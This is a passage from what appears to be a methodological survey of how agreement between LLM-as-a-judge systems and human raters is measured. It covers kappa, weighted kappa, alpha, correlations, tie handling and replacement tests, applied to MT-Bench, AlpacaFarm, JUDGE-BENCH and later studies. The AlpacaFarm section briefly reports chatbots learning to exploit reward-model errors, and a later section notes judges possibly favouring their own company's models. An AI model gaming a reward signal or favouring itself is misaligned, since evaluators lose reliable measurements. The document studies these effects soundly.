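All three are legitimate if the study says which it used. Zheng and colleagues reported their results on MT-Bench, their set of two-turn questions, both with and without ties. If the judge may also declare ties and the study drops those too, agreement can be inflated further. A judge that declared a tie on exactly the 8 pairs it would have got wrong would reach 100%. A study can also induce ties deliberately. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* includes a judging prompt that discounts presentation so aggressively that it shows how far a judge can move towards abstaining. Judging each pair in both orders, the usual precaution against position bias, also produces a tie whenever the two orders give different winners.

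In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges on MT-Bench and found that a judge with 85% agreement had a kappa of about 0.48. The treatment of ties probably explains the gap. Their agreement figure leaves out the pairs that people called ties, while their kappa seems to include them. If people call ties on 20% of pairs and a judge that never does so matches them on 85% of the rest, kappa over all the pairs is 0.47. Norman, Rivera and Hughes instead attribute the gap to the benchmark's balanced labels, which they say raise expected agreement. But the formula implies that balanced labels lower it, and 85% agreement on two balanced classes would give a kappa of 0.70. On RewardBench, where every pair has a preferred answer, their best MT-Bench judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 95.6% agreement and a kappa of 0.90, close to the 0.91 that two balanced classes would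 give.

### Ordered scales

Raw agreement and ordinary kappa both ignore the order of scores on a 1-to-5 scale. If the human rater gives a 5, both measures treat a 4 from the AI judge as being as large a disagreement as a 1.

Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a penalty that grows with its size:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed penalty) / (average penalty expected by chance)

In weighted kappa, the penalty for a disagreement depends on how far apart the two scores are. With linear weights, it is the number of levels between them. With quadratic weights, it is that number squared, so a one-level disagreement has a penalty of 1 and a four-level disagreement has a penalty of 16. If two raters each spread 100 scores evenly over five levels and match on 90, ordinary kappa is 0.88 no matter how far apart the other 10 pairs are. Quadratic weighted kappa is 0.98 if those 10 pairs are one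 level apart and 0.60 if they are at opposite ends of the scale.

In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an AI judge scored how much of a hidden equation a model had recovered, on five levels from unrelated to complete. Five experts scored 135 of the same submissions, and the judge matched their combined label on 66.7% of them. But quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.84, within the 0.74 to 0.90 range for pairs of experts.

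The two figures are consistent. Of the 45 misses, 43 were one level apart and 2 were further apart. If those 2 were two levels apart, the average penalty was 51 / 135 = 0.38. The judge seldom used the bottom level, and two raters spreading scores evenly over the other four would have an average penalty of 2.5 by chance. Weighted kappa would then be 1 − 0.38 / 2.5 = 0.85. Ordinary kappa would be about 0.56 on the same assumptions.

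Weighted kappa suits scores that will be averaged, but it can hide errors that matter at a cut-off. Ben Sghaier, Weyssow and Sahraoui (2026), in *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness*, had a model rate the clarity of code review comments from 1 to 10. Its kappa against human labels was 0.64 without weights and 0.97 with quadratic weights. But one of their pipelines rewrites any comment whose clarity score is below 7, so a disagreement between 6 and 7 barely affects weighted kappa but determines whether the comment is rewritten.

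Weighted kappa compares two raters at a time. Krippendorff's alpha handles any number:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the average difference between two ratings of the same item. Expected disagreement is the average difference between ratings drawn from the whole pool, regardless of item. The researcher chooses how to measure the difference, so alpha works for both categories and ordered scores. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) chose alpha partly because it can be calculated when some ratings are missing. For the judges in the table, alpha is 0.80, 0.45, 0.59 and −0.05. With two raters and unordered verdicts, it is close to kappa, so it also falls when one verdict is rare.

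*Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) had three people score a student-policy chatbot's answers from 0 to 2. All three gave the same correctness score to only 55.8% of the answers, and the disagreements were often between 1 and 2. Alpha was 0.69. Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to several raters but treats scores as unordered, was lower on the same ratings.

### Right order, wrong level

Some users only need the judge to put answers in the right order. Spearman's correlation turns each rater's scores into ranks and measures how closely the ranks follow each other, from −1 to 1. Kendall's tau is the share of item pairs that the two raters order the same way minus the share they order oppositely, and it also runs from −1 to 1. *Through the Judge's Eyes* (2025) describes rank correlation as the most used measure in research on language models as raters. Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves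 and measures how closely they follow a straight line.

Correlation coefficients don't show whether a judge is uniformly too lenient. If a rater gives four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the judge gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5, every correlation is 1 but exact agreement is zero. This leniency does no harm if the judge only ranks answers, or compares models that it alone has scored. But if the pass mark is 3, the rater fails two of the answers and the judge fails one.

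The problem shows up in the mean signed difference and the mean absolute error. The mean signed difference, which *M-GATE* (2026) reports for its translation judges, is the judge's average score minus the rater's, here +1. The mean absolute error is the average size of the gap between their scores, regardless of direction. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, reports this error alongside the correlations. It also reports kappa on the pass-or-fail decision, because a high correlation doesn't guarantee agreement at the pass mark. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) also uses kappa after its correlation analysis.

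### When nearly every rating is high

DischargeBench shows the opposite failure, in which raters agree on the level of the scores but not on their order. Two emergency physicians rated conversations between the chatbots and simulated patients from 1 to 5 on naturalness, responsiveness, clarity and clinical relevance. Averaged over the four criteria, AC2 with quadratic weights was 0.87 between the physicians and 0.82 between the judge and the physicians, but Spearman's correlation was only 0.21 and 0.28, respectively.

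The ratings were bunched at the top of the scale. One physician gave 5 for clarity in 42 of 45 conversations, and the other scored about a point lower. On clarity and clinical relevance, they gave the same score only 40 to 55% of the time but were within a point 85 to 90% of the time, which is enough for a high AC2. Their rank correlation on both qualities was about zero, so they agreed very little about which conversations were better. These correlations are imprecise because both physicians rated only 20 of the conversations.

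So Jang and colleagues can claim that the judge and the physicians agree that most of these conversations are good, but not that the judge can tell a good one from a slightly better one. They suggest a sharper rubric for the two weak qualities. More varied conversations would also help, since any correlation shrinks when the items are nearly alike. For the same reason, *M-GATE* dismisses agreement within a narrow band of scores in its own data as uninformative and spreads its sample across the whole scale.

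### Words for kappa

Papers often describe kappa values with verbal labels. The most common scheme comes from the biostatisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch, who in 1977 called values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". They acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary.

Other authors use different cutoffs for these labels. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) calls kappas of 0.75 and 0.68 "substantial", while *AdversaBench* (2026) gives "moderate" as the usual label for 0.6 to 0.8. The same ratings can also get different labels depending on whether kappa is weighted. Ben Sghaier and colleagues call the clarity kappa of 0.64 "substantial" and the weighted kappa of 0.97, from the same scores, "perfect".

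Judges with the same label can also differ in how many violations they miss. Two judges in the table are "moderate" on the Landis and Koch scale, but one misses half of the answers that break the investment rule and the other misses one in ten.

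## Comparing the judge with how well people agree among themselves

Labels for kappa such as "moderate" don't account for how hard the items are. A kappa of 0.6 between a judge and a rater would be poor for checking whether an answer contains a date, but remarkable for deciding which of two poems is better. Researchers therefore usually compare judge–human agreement with human–human agreement on the same items. If two physicians agree on 75% of answers, it is unreasonable to expect a judge to agree with either of them on 95%.

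A judge can agree with human raters more closely than they agree with each other without being better than the raters it replaces. Many papers nevertheless treat human–human agreement as a ceiling and consider a judge that reaches it as good as a person.

### Why it isn't a ceiling

Suppose three raters check whether answers break a rule, and each is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. Any two of them agree when both are right (64% of items) or both are wrong (4%), so they agree on 68% of items. A judge that is always right agrees with each rater whenever that rater is right, which is 80% of the time. Two raters agree less often than this because both make mistakes.

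The comparison becomes more misleading when the judge is scored against the majority label, which is right 89.6% of the time. A judge that is right 80% of the time, like each rater, matches that label on 74% of items. This is six points above human–human agreement, even though the judge is no more accurate than any individual rater.

| Judge | Agreement with one rater | Agreement with the majority of three |
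|---|---|---|
| Right 80% of the time, like each rater | 68% | 74% |
| Always right | 80% | 90% |
| Always repeats the majority label | 84% | 100% |

The last judge is wrong on a tenth of the items, and it still outscores the judge that is always right.

The asymmetry can also work against the judge. A rater whose own vote helped form the majority matches it on 84% of items, while an equally good judge, which had no vote, matches it on only 74%.

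### One manager against sixteen

*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) makes this mistake. Sixteen managers rated a chatbot's advice on ten business scenarios from 1 to 5 on four criteria, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the judge, scored the same advice. The average rank correlation between pairs of managers was 0.158, while the correlation between the judge and the managers' mean score was 0.715. The paper concludes that the judge agrees with the managers' combined opinion more consistently than any single manager agrees with another.

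An average of 16 people is much easier to agree with than one person, because individual quirks partly cancel out. A seventeenth manager's correlation with that average would probably have been above 0.158 too. If managers correlate at 0.158 with each other, the standard formula for averages gives a correlation of about 0.34 between a typical manager and the mean of 15 others, and about 0.33 between the judge and a single manager. These figures are rough because the formula is for ordinary correlations, not rank correlations. The judge therefore scores about 0.72 against a manager's 0.34 when each is compared with an average, and 0.33 against 0.16 when each is compared with a single manager.

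So the judge may well have followed the consensus better than a typical manager, but by much less than the published numbers suggest. The claim about "any single expert" is also too strong, because at least one pair of managers correlated at 0.88. The managers' scores averaged 4.58, which leaves little variation for them to agree about. The judge averaged 3.53 and came within a point of the managers' mean on only 57.5% of the ratings.

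A fair comparison leaves out one person at a time. The researcher sets aside the first manager, averages the other 15 managers' ratings, and correlates that average with the first manager's ratings and with the judge's. After doing this for all 16, the researcher can compare the judge's average correlation with the managers'.

The judge and the human raters have to be scored against the same target, which is easy to get slightly wrong. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) scored each rater against the mean of the other raters but scored the judges against the mean of all the raters. They warn that their human score therefore doesn't set an upper limit for a judge. On one of their datasets, which has people's ratings of answers to online forum questions, the human score was 55.4% and every judge reached at least 65%. But a rule that used only whether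 ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer reached 68.1%, so a judge could beat the human score there without reading the answer.

### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns the leave-one-out idea into a statistical test of whether a model can replace human annotators.

1. At least three people label a random sample of 50 to 100 items, and the judge labels the same items.
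2. The researcher sets aside annotator A. On each item, A and the judge each get a score, which is the share of the remaining annotators whose label they match. For numerical ratings, the score is based on the distance from the remaining ratings.
3. The researcher counts how often the judge does at least as well as A, and how often A does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
4. A t-test checks whether the judge's share is significantly higher than A's share minus an allowance, written ε, for the money and effort that the judge saves.
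5. The researcher repeats this for every annotator and corrects for having run several tests.
6. The winning rate is the share of annotators against whom the judge succeeds. The judge passes if the rate is at least 0.5.

Suppose that on 100 items the judge is closer to the other annotators on 14, annotator A is closer on 20, and they tie on 66. Counting ties for both, the judge's share is 80% and A's is 86%, so the judge is slightly worse. With an allowance of 0.2, the test is whether the judge is less than 20 points behind, and the result is significant (p is about 0.009). With an allowance of 0.1, it isn't significant. With the same proportions on 50 items, p for the 0.2 allowance rises to about 0.05, and the judge fails after the correction in step 5 if the other annotators give similar results.

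Whether a judge passes depends heavily on the allowance. In experiments by Calderon and colleagues, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when the allowance was above 0.3, and nearly all failed when it was below 0.05. They suggest 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 when they are trained workers and 0.1 when they are crowd workers, because experts are expensive and hard to find, so a judge that replaces them saves more. But mistakes are often most harmful in expert work, where these values give the judge the most slack. Calderon and colleagues do say that the harm from mistakes could justify a different value.

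They ran the test on ten datasets with six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and small open models from Meta and Mistral. With a plain prompt, at least one model passed on every dataset except MT-Bench and SummEval, a set of rated summaries. Two models passed on SummEval once the prompt included four worked examples. GPT-4o's results on the five datasets with categories as labels show how much the test can differ from the usual comparison.

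| Dataset | Human–human agreement | GPT-4o's agreement with the majority | Allowance | Winning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment in restaurant reviews | 86% | 90% | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Framing of climate articles | 79% | 80% | 0.15 | 1.0 |
| Emotional support for queer youth | 69% | 63% | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| MT-Bench | 66% | 68% | 0.2 | 0 |
| Relationship between two words | 33% | 38% | 0.1 | 0.5 |

A study that compared only the first two columns would have called GPT-4o "human-level" on MT-Bench, where it beat none of the three annotators, and rejected it on emotional support, where it passed. The MT-Bench failure may partly reflect a lack of data. Each item had only about two annotators, so leaving one out meant comparing GPT-4o with a single remaining person.

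On the word task, GPT-4o passed even though it matched the majority on only 38% of items, because the people hardly agreed with each other either. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a researcher could deliberately recruit weak annotators to help a judge pass. They ask researchers to publish the human–human agreement alongside the result and, when that agreement is low, to use an allowance below 0.1 and more items.

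A judge can also pass because the ratings are lopsided. People gave the top score for consistency to 89% of the SummEval summaries. The small Mistral model did the same and passed on that criterion, though its scores over the whole dataset correlated only 0.12 with people's. The other models gave the top score about 30% of the time. A judge that never flags anything raises the same problem, and Calderon and colleagues describe a version of the test that gives rare labels more weight. They also recommend testing each criterion separately. On photographs of skin lesions, every model they tried passed the test for colour features but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

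They prove that the highest-scoring judge for categories is one that always predicts the majority vote, like the last judge in the first table above. So a pass means that, after the allowance, the judge resembles the panel at least about as closely as the panel's members resemble each other.

### Testing for equivalence

In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) ask whether replacing one human rater with a model noticeably changes agreement within the group. They calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the human group, then recalculate it with the model's labels in place of each person's in turn. To see how much alpha varies by chance, they repeat the calculation on hundreds of random resamples of the items, using the same resample for the human and mixed groups.

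The last step calls for an equivalence test, which requires evidence that any change in alpha is too small to matter. An ordinary significance test is designed to detect a difference, so a small study could find none simply because it had too little data. For the equivalence test, the researcher first sets the largest change that would not matter. One test then has to rule out a larger fall in alpha, and a second has to rule out a larger rise.

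The model passed on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings (p = 0.004), but not on PolitiFact, a collection of fact-checked political claims (p = 0.155). The PolitiFact result means that the data could not rule out a difference that matters between the model and the annotators, but it doesn't prove that they differ.

Under the method of He and colleagues, a model that is more reliable than the person it replaces can raise alpha enough to fail, whereas its reliability would help it on the alternative annotator test. Substitution also has less effect on a large panel. The replaced person belongs to two of the three pairs on a panel of three, but to only nine of the 45 pairs on a panel of ten, so the same margin is easier to meet with ten people. The method also measures only how consistent the group is. If a person and a model each disagreed with the panel on a tenth of the items, but on different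 ones, replacing the person with the model would barely change alpha.

### When people are unsure

Both methods are easier to misread when the human labels are uncertain. Rao and Callison-Burch cite *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan and colleagues, 2025) for the point that uncertain labels can make a machine appear to perform at human level.

Adding difficult items to a test set narrows the gap between judge–human and human–human agreement, even though the judge hasn't changed. On an item where people are effectively tossing a coin, two raters agree half the time, and so do a rater and any judge, however bad. If people always get the clear items right and the judge gets 10% of them wrong, judge–human agreement is ten points lower than human–human agreement on those items. The gap over the whole set is five points if half the items are toss-ups and one point if nine-tenths are.

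The remedy is to report unanimous and split items separately, as Rao and Callison-Burch do. This is imperfect because three raters choosing at random between two options will all agree a quarter of the time.

### What 90 responses can support

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a validation of typical size. The benchmark tests whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment, for example by flattering users or failing to say that they are AI. Claude Opus 4.6 judges whether each response breaks a given requirement. To check the judge, six people from the research group labelled 90 responses, working in three pairs that each labelled 30.

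The judge agreed with individual annotators 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), and the annotators agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76). Huang and colleagues conclude that the judge agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other. The comparison is fair because both figures measure agreement with one person, not with a majority, but the number of responses is a problem.

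Kappa between the judge and a single annotator ranged from 0.43 to 0.86. The lowest value comes from 23 matches out of 30, an agreement rate with a 95% confidence interval of about 59% to 88%. Each annotator rated so few responses that their agreement with the judge could differ this much by chance.

The two annotators gave different labels to 10 responses. Because the labels are yes or no, the judge had to disagree with exactly one annotator on each of these, which accounts for 10 of its 24 disagreements with individual annotators. The other 14 come from seven responses where the annotators agreed and the judge contradicted both. That is 9% of the 80 responses, with an interval from about 4% to 17%. This rate is probably more useful than either kappa for someone deciding whether to trust the judge.

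Overall, the judge was 2.2 points behind a second human annotator, with an interval from about nine points behind to four or five points ahead. This suggests the judge is unlikely to be more than about nine points worse than another person from this group, but it doesn't show that the two are equally good. Narrowing the interval to three points either way would take roughly 500 responses with two annotators each. The alternative annotator test works with 50 to 100 items only because its allowance is so wide.

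Huang and colleagues ran a second study with 180 new responses, 20 for each of nine requirements, and the gap was larger. Kappa was 0.65 between the judge and people, compared with 0.73 between people. On flattery, the annotators agreed on 18 of 20 responses, and the judge contradicted both of them on five of those 18. Twenty responses are too few to measure such a gap precisely, but they can show a large one that isn't visible in the figure pooled across requirements.

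### Judges that agree with each other

Two other judges, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had lower kappas with the annotators on flattery (0.38 and 0.33) than Claude Opus 4.6 (0.44). But when Huang and colleagues ran all three judges on the full set of about 90,000 verdicts, flattery was among the requirements on which the judges agreed with each other most, with kappas of 0.68 to 0.82. Comparing the judges only with each other would have made flattery look like one of the most reliable parts of the benchmark.

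Agreement between judges can be high because they are usually right or because they make the same mistakes. Two judges that are each right 80% of the time agree on 68% of yes-or-no items if their mistakes are independent, and on all of them if they are wrong on the same items. Two judges that are always right also agree on all of them, so the agreement figure alone can't distinguish shared mistakes from perfect accuracy.

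Rao and Callison-Burch measured how much judges share mistakes, using rated essays, chatbot replies and dialogues. They compared three inexpensive language models with Jev, a model that returns only probabilities for a fixed list of answers. Despite Jev's different design, the judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels on all seven datasets with graded scales. On learners' essays, average weighted kappa was 0.38 between judges and 0.18 between judges and labels.

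Rao and Callison-Burch then took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven datasets. The three language models gave 252 verdicts on these items, and 96.0% of them repeated Jev's wrong answer. The expected share was 50.3%, based on how often each model gave that answer to other items with the same criterion and human label. The observed share hardly changed when they used more expensive models from the same three companies. No panel of judges was significantly more accurate than its best member.

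"Wrong" here means different from the human label, and some of the labels may be mistaken. Of the 72 confident errors on datasets with several raters per item, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed. Rao and Callison-Burch say that noisy labels, or a shared tendency to score lower than people, could explain why the judges agree more with each other. They can't tell these explanations apart with their data, and no one could from the judges' verdicts alone.

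### A judge that agrees with itself

Getting the same answer from one judge over several runs is even weaker evidence. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, score 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. Llama gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. But their correlations with the average of nine human raters were only 0.275 and 0.340. Llama's scores were 23 points too high on average.

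These are weak judges by current standards, and the answers came from a version of GPT-2, a very small model. The human raters' scores also correlated with each other at 0.967, far higher than on most panels, so the contrast is probably starker than usual. The same thing can happen with newer models. Rao and Callison-Burch ran a judge that Perplexity released in October 2026 twice on a sample of items, a few minutes apart, and it gave each item the same verdict both times. But on one set of rated dialogues, it matched the human label only 41% of the time.

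Running a judge more than once is still useful because inconsistency limits how good a judge can be. If a judge repeats its verdict on only 82% of yes-or-no items, a single run can't be expected to match any fixed set of labels on more than 90% of the items.

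## Agreement rates reported for everyday chat and general text

The claim that a strong model agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other comes from 2023 experiments by Zheng and colleagues. They reported that GPT-4 reached "over 80% agreement" with human raters, the same level the raters reached with each other. That figure excludes every comparison in which either side declared a tie. Including them lowers it by almost 20 points.

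### MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena

The 58 raters cast about 3,000 votes on MT-Bench's 80 questions and earned $20 for every 20 questions they judged. Their instructions closely followed GPT-4's prompt, with an added request to use the tie button sparingly. For some questions, such as maths problems, they could look at a reference solution.

The other source of votes was Chatbot Arena, a public website where a user asks two anonymous models a question and votes for the better reply. Zheng and colleagues sampled 3,000 of these votes, cast from 2,114 IP addresses, and had GPT-4 judge the same conversations.

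They calculated agreement in two ways. One counts every comparison and treats a tie as a verdict like any other, including the cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers swapped places. The other keeps only the comparisons in which both sides picked a winner. The MT-Bench results were:

| | GPT-4 and one rater | Two raters | Random verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties dropped, first turn | 85% | 81% | 50% |
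| Ties dropped, second turn | 85% | 82% | 50% |
| Ties counted, first turn | 66% | 63% | 33% |
| Ties counted, second turn | 66% | 67% | 33% |

The famous figure comes from the top two rows. With ties counted, GPT-4 agrees with a rater on two-thirds of comparisons. That is three percentage points more often than a second rater does on the first turn, but one point less often on the second.

Dropping ties removes about a third of the comparisons (on the first turn, 859 of 1,343 remain). The counts imply that GPT-4 and the raters agreed on about a third of those removed, and that two raters agreed on a little over a quarter. In most of the removed comparisons, one side saw a difference and the other didn't. Leaving them out does little harm if the aim is to find which of two models usually wins, but it makes the agreement rate misleading if every verdict will become a training label, because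 the contested pairs get labels too.

Counting ties also widens the gap between judges. On Chatbot Arena with ties dropped, GPT-4 agreed with users 87% of the time, Claude-v1 84% and GPT-3.5 83%. With ties counted, the figures were 64%, 53% and 54%. The two weaker judges more often changed their verdict when the order of the answers was swapped, and these inconsistent verdicts counted as ties. Dropping ties removed about half of their comparisons, against 37% of GPT-4's, including many of the pairs they had trouble judging.

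Chatbot Arena can't measure how often people agree with each other, because only the user who asked a question votes on the replies. The comparison between GPT-4 and people therefore uses only MT-Bench, which has 479 pairs of votes without ties for the first turn and 474 for the second. With 479 pairs, the margin of error on the 81% agreement between people is at least 3.5 points either way, almost as large as GPT-4's lead.

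Zheng and colleagues also calculated how often individual raters matched the majority of raters, and treated this as the upper limit for any judge's agreement with individual raters. On the first turn with ties counted, the limit was 81% and GPT-4 reached 66%. With ties dropped, the figures were 90% and 85%. The first gap looks large for a judge at "human level", but it overstates the room for improvement by an unknown amount, because each rater's own vote helps form the majority and the study averaged fewer than two votes per pair of answers.

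Some of the paper's authors also rated answers, and GPT-4 agreed with them on 92% of 201 first-turn comparisons without ties. They may have rated more carefully than the recruits, or the agreement may be high because they wrote the judging prompt.

MT-Bench compared six models, ranging from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, which Meta had not tuned for conversation. Excluding ties, agreement rose from 70% for evenly matched models to nearly 100% for the most unequal, so the average depends on how many lopsided pairs the test includes. Researchers who now compare leading models with each other will have few such pairs, so their comparisons will be harder to judge than MT-Bench's were.

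### Two early studies of training labels

For *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) created 13 simulated annotators as a cheap substitute for the crowd workers whose choices train chatbots. They did this by giving OpenAI's models different prompts and examples. Neither the simulated annotators nor the crowd workers could choose a tie. The simulated annotators matched the majority of three crowd workers 65% of the time, and a crowd worker who wasn't one of the three matched the same majority 66% of the time. The best single GPT-4 prompt reached 68%.

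Of 34 candidate crowd workers, Dubois and colleagues kept the 16 who agreed with them on more than 70% of a qualification test, so these workers already shared some of the authors' preferences.

The 65% agreement on AlpacaFarm is far below the 85% on MT-Bench, even though both figures exclude ties. Much of the difference probably arises because both answers in an AlpacaFarm training pair came from the same small model and were often similar in quality.

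Even so, the simulated annotators ranked whole models almost exactly as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The correlation was 0.94 among only the models that Dubois and colleagues had trained. Each model answered 805 instructions, so random mistakes had little effect on the rankings.

The simulated annotators still favored ChatGPT and GPT-4 more than people did, which the rankings alone would not have shown. They preferred ChatGPT's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 61% of the time, compared with 53% for people. For GPT-4 the figures were 79% and 70%. The judges were also OpenAI models, so self-preference could explain the gap, but so could better judgment of quality.

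*AlpacaFarm* also gives a reason not to choose a judge by agreement alone. The single GPT-4 prompt agreed with people slightly more than the 13 simulated annotators did, but it was a worse simulation. When Dubois and colleagues pushed training on human labels far enough, the chatbots got worse because they learned to exploit errors in the reward model. The same happened with the simulated annotators after the researchers randomly flipped some of their labels to make them less consistent. It did not happen with the single prompt, whose verdicts varied much less than people's, so a researcher relying on it would have kept training for too long.

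The other early study, by Lee and colleagues, used Google's PaLM 2 to label pairs for training. The largest version chose the same summary as the human annotator 78.0% of the time. Lee and colleagues compared this with an earlier estimate that people agree on 73 to 77% of the pairs in that dataset, and concluded that the judge did well in absolute terms.

The two figures may not cover the same items. If the human estimate includes the low-confidence pairs that Lee and colleagues removed, the human raters had the harder test. The 78.0% is also the best result from 11 prompts tested on one set of examples. Most of the other prompts scored within three points of it, but one with eight worked examples reached only 69.8%.

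The dialogue results, which are closer to everyday chat, are lower. The best prompts reached 69.1% agreement when the annotators had chosen the more helpful reply and 72.1% when they had chosen the safer one. The paper gives no human–human agreement figure for either.

### Twenty datasets instead of one

Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, tested whether such results carry over to other kinds of text. Their JUDGE-BENCH collection has 20 datasets with more than 70,000 items that people had already rated, including translations, summaries and conversations. Eleven models rated the same items, using the original raters' instructions where available. The study measured agreement using Cohen's kappa for categories and Spearman's correlation for graded scores.

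OpenAI's GPT-4o was the best model overall, with an average kappa of 0.28 and an average correlation of 0.50, but its individual results varied widely.

| Material | Measure | GPT-4o | One rater against the combined raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (LLMBar, ordinary cases) | Kappa | 0.84 | not given |
| Summaries (QAGS) | Kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Conversation (Persona Chat) | Kappa | 0.24 | 0.88 |
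| Conversation (Topical Chat) | Kappa | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| Recipes | Correlation | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Conversation (Persona Chat) | Correlation | 0.22 | 0.61 |

Bavaresco and colleagues call the last column an upper bound, although GPT-4o exceeds it on recipes, which can happen for the reasons given in the comparison of judges with panels. The conversation rows matter most for anyone evaluating chatbots. Lopsided ratings can lower kappa, but they would lower the human figure too, so they can't explain why the raters did so much better than GPT-4o on the same material.

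Agreement also depended on which quality was being judged, and no model did best on every quality. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 did best on verbosity and on whether a sentence is acceptable, while two open models from Mistral did best on coherence and consistency. Every model agreed poorly with people about how engaging a text is. A judge validated for coherence still needs a separate check for engagement.

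All the models agreed better with raters about human-written text than about machine-written text. Bavaresco and colleagues see this as a sign that models favour machine-written text, but the difference may also arise because raters judged the two kinds of text on different criteria. They usually judged the human-written text for properties such as grammaticality or toxicity, and the machine-written text for how well a system had done its job, which may be harder to agree on. Separating the two explanations would require people and models to answer the same prompts, and raters and judges to apply the same criteria to both sets of answers. The higher agreement on human-written text is of little use for evaluating chatbots, because the text to be judged is always machine-written.

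On graded scores, every model also agreed better with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues speculate that non-experts rely more on surface features, as models may do. If they are right, validating a judge against crowd workers will tend to overstate its quality.

Some of the lowest scores partly reflect refusals. When a model declined to give a usable verdict, the researchers substituted a random one, which pushes agreement towards zero on sensitive subjects. JUDGE-BENCH shows that the MT-Bench result is far from holding for text in general, but it doesn't contradict that result because it leaves out pairwise preferences.

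### Newer judges

In 2023, more capable judges agreed with people more often. On summaries, the agreement rates for three versions of PaLM 2, from smallest to largest, were 62.7%, 73.8% and 78.0%. On Chatbot Arena, GPT-4's agreement rate was ten points higher than GPT-3.5's, with ties counted.

It is hard to establish whether this continued, because there seems to be no series that scores leading judges from 2023 to 2026 against the same votes with the same treatment of ties. MT-Bench comes closest because later researchers have reused its votes. In 2023 GPT-4 matched the majority of MT-Bench raters 67% of the time on the first turn and 68% on the second, counting ties. Calderon, Reichart and Dror later measured 68% for GPT-4o. The judge with 85% agreement in the 2026 study by Norman, Rivera and Hughes only equals GPT-4's figure with ties excluded. The calculations may differ in detail, but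 these figures don't suggest a large rise.

Flat agreement rates on MT-Bench are weak evidence about the judges' ability, though. Individual raters matched the majority only 90% of the time with ties dropped, so even a judge that always sided with the majority would score only about five points higher than GPT-4. The votes have also been public since 2023, so newer models may have seen them in training.

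Newer datasets avoid that problem but bring their own raters and tasks.

*Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) compares AI-human agreement with agreement between people on research project ideas proposed by AI systems. People and two AI judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, judged 150 pairs of ideas, choosing one idea or declaring a tie. The AI judges gave exactly the same verdict as a person on 63.7% and 65.0% of comparisons, while two people did so on only 44.0% (interval 30% to 58%).

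In most mismatches, one rater called a tie and the other picked a winner. GPT-5.6 Sol and a person picked opposite winners in only 10% of comparisons, Claude Opus 4.8 and a person in about 7%, and two people in 10%. If the two raters never both called a tie, dropping ties would give agreement rates of 86% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 90% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 81% for two people. Any shared ties would lower all three figures. So judges released three years after GPT-4 agree with people at rates close to GPT-4's 85% and 81% on very different material, at least when agreement is calculated the same way.

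The human agreement rate can also mislead when the judge is compared with a majority vote instead of a single person. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 crowd workers each saw ten of 50 pairs of arguments and chose one argument from each pair. The AI judge agreed with the majority on 72.0% of the pairs, while two workers agreed with each other 56.0% of the time. Agreement of 56% between two people implies a typical split of about 67 to 33. If every pair split that way, the judge would agree with a single worker about 58% of the time, and its lead over a second worker would be two points instead of 16.

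Some evidence suggests that general ability no longer limits agreement. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery Through Human Alignment* (2026) scored four judges against the majority vote of human annotators on answers about drug discovery. GPT-5 agreed least on every component of the rating, behind even Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed most overall. Although the subject is specialised, the result shows that a newer judge needs its own validation, even if an older one has already been validated.

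*LLMAdBench* (2026) collected people's preferences about advertising in chatbot replies. Eight judges, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, worked from a prompt alone. Their pooled verdicts matched the human labels less well than those of Qwen3-8B, a single small model trained on human preferences. The larger models probably did worse because they had no way of knowing how much advertising these people would tolerate, rather than because they lacked reasoning ability.

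A direct test would run old and new judges on the same fresh votes. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does this with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 on 1,401 recent Chatbot Arena votes, in order to study ways of correcting a judge's errors. But all of those votes compare Claude Opus 4 with one of three other models, and two judges, one of them a small model, are too few to show a trend.

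### Translation

In JUDGE-BENCH, models rated translations directly. GPT-4o's correlation with human scores was 0.63 for English to German and 0.54 for Chinese to English on material from a 2020 competition, but only 0.22 and 0.17 on material from 2023. No model that gave mostly valid answers exceeded 0.23 on the 2023 material.

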